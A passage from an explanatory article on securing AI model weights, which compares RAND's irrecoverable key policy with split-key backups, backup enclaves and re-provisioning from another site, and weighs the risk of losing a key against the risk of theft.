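RAND accepts that outcome at level 5. Its "irrecoverable key policy" bans key retrieval, so employees also have nobody who can recover a lost key for them.

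The rule is this harsh because recovery systems attract thieves. RAND's experts described organisations with several layers of encryption and access control in which a few people had "break glass" access to all the relevant keys, for emergencies or legal compliance. Some of these people worked in legal departments and knew little about security. An attacker who tricked one of them could bypass every other defence.

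Whether to keep a backup key depends on who would be harmed if something went wrong. If a key is permanently lost, the company may have to spend tens of millions of dollars retraining the model. If a backup key leaks, the company can't get the weights back, and a dangerous model would harm other people too. RAND's rule is therefore reasonable for the models that level 5 is meant for. For an ordinary commercial model, permanent loss could easily be worse than a leak, so a carefully protected backup key makes sense.

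#### Split backups

A split backup divides the key among several people so that no one person can use it. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, works like this for five holders, any three of whom can recover the key:

1. The enclave treats the key as a number, k, and picks two random numbers, a and b.
2. It calculates f(x) = k + ax + bx² for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, using arithmetic modulo a large prime number.
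3. It encrypts one result to each holder and erases a and b.
4. To recover the key, three holders send their results to an attested enclave, which finds the only curve through those three points and calculates f(0), which is k.

Two holders together learn nothing about k, because for every possible value of k, exactly one curve passes through their two points. The holders' parts must be combined in an enclave. If they were combined on a laptop, a thief would only need to compromise that laptop to get k.

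The number of holders needed to rebuild the key determines whether it is more likely to be lost or stolen. Suppose each part has a 5 percent chance of being lost and a separate 5 percent chance of being stolen.

| Parts needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

These figures assume that each loss or theft is independent, which is optimistic. An intelligence agency that can recruit or hack one holder will try the others, and five employees in the same office may use the same vulnerable model of laptop. Choosing holders from different organisations and countries makes the assumption more realistic but slows recovery.

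#### Backup enclaves

Several enclaves can each hold the key, as in the key service described earlier, so that no person has any part of it. This protects well against one server failing, but each extra copy gives a thief another machine to attack. If each machine had a 1 percent chance of leaking the key, the key would leak about 3 percent of the time with three copies and about 63 percent with a hundred. Secret Network, an extreme example, kept its seed on every node, so it was very unlikely to lose the seed, but one vulnerable PC was enough to expose it.

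It is unclear whether backup enclaves satisfy RAND's level 5. No employee can request the key from them, which removes the danger of break-glass access. But they still let a replacement server retrieve an existing key, which RAND forbids on a strict reading.

#### Re-provisioning from another copy

RAND's rule bans recovering a key, but it doesn't limit the company to one copy of its weights. At level 4, RAND allows several protected installations, each with its own copy. If every copy has an independent key, the company can abandon an encrypted file whose key is gone and replace it from another site:

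1. Several people, including a senior executive, approve the new copy, as RAND requires from level 3.
2. An enclave at the surviving site and a new one at the failed site check each other's attestations and agree on a temporary key.
3. The surviving enclave sends the weights encrypted under that key.
4. The new enclave generates its own data key, encrypts the weights and saves them.
5. Both enclaves erase the temporary key, and the company deletes the unreadable file.

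No data key leaves the enclave that generated it, so this method fits RAND's wording better than the others do.

Copying the model to another enclave requires a program that can send the complete weights out of an enclave, which level 4 forbids for the program that runs the model. The company would need a separate, audited copying program and a release policy that accepts this program only after the required approvals. Anyone who could bypass those approvals could copy the model to their own enclave.

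| Method | What a thief has to compromise | What causes permanent loss | Fit with RAND's level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split backup | Enough holders | Too many missing parts | Conflicts, because it exists to retrieve the key |
| Backup enclaves | Any one enclave | Failure of every enclave | Doubtful on a strict reading |
| Re-provisioning | Any protected copy, or the approvals for copying | Loss of every copy or its key | Fits, because nobody retrieves the lost key |

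Re-provisioning works only while at least one other site can still decrypt its weights. Like the copies of a key service, the sites shouldn't share a provider or install updates at the same time. The company should also rehearse a full recovery with a worthless model before it deletes the last plaintext copy of the real one.
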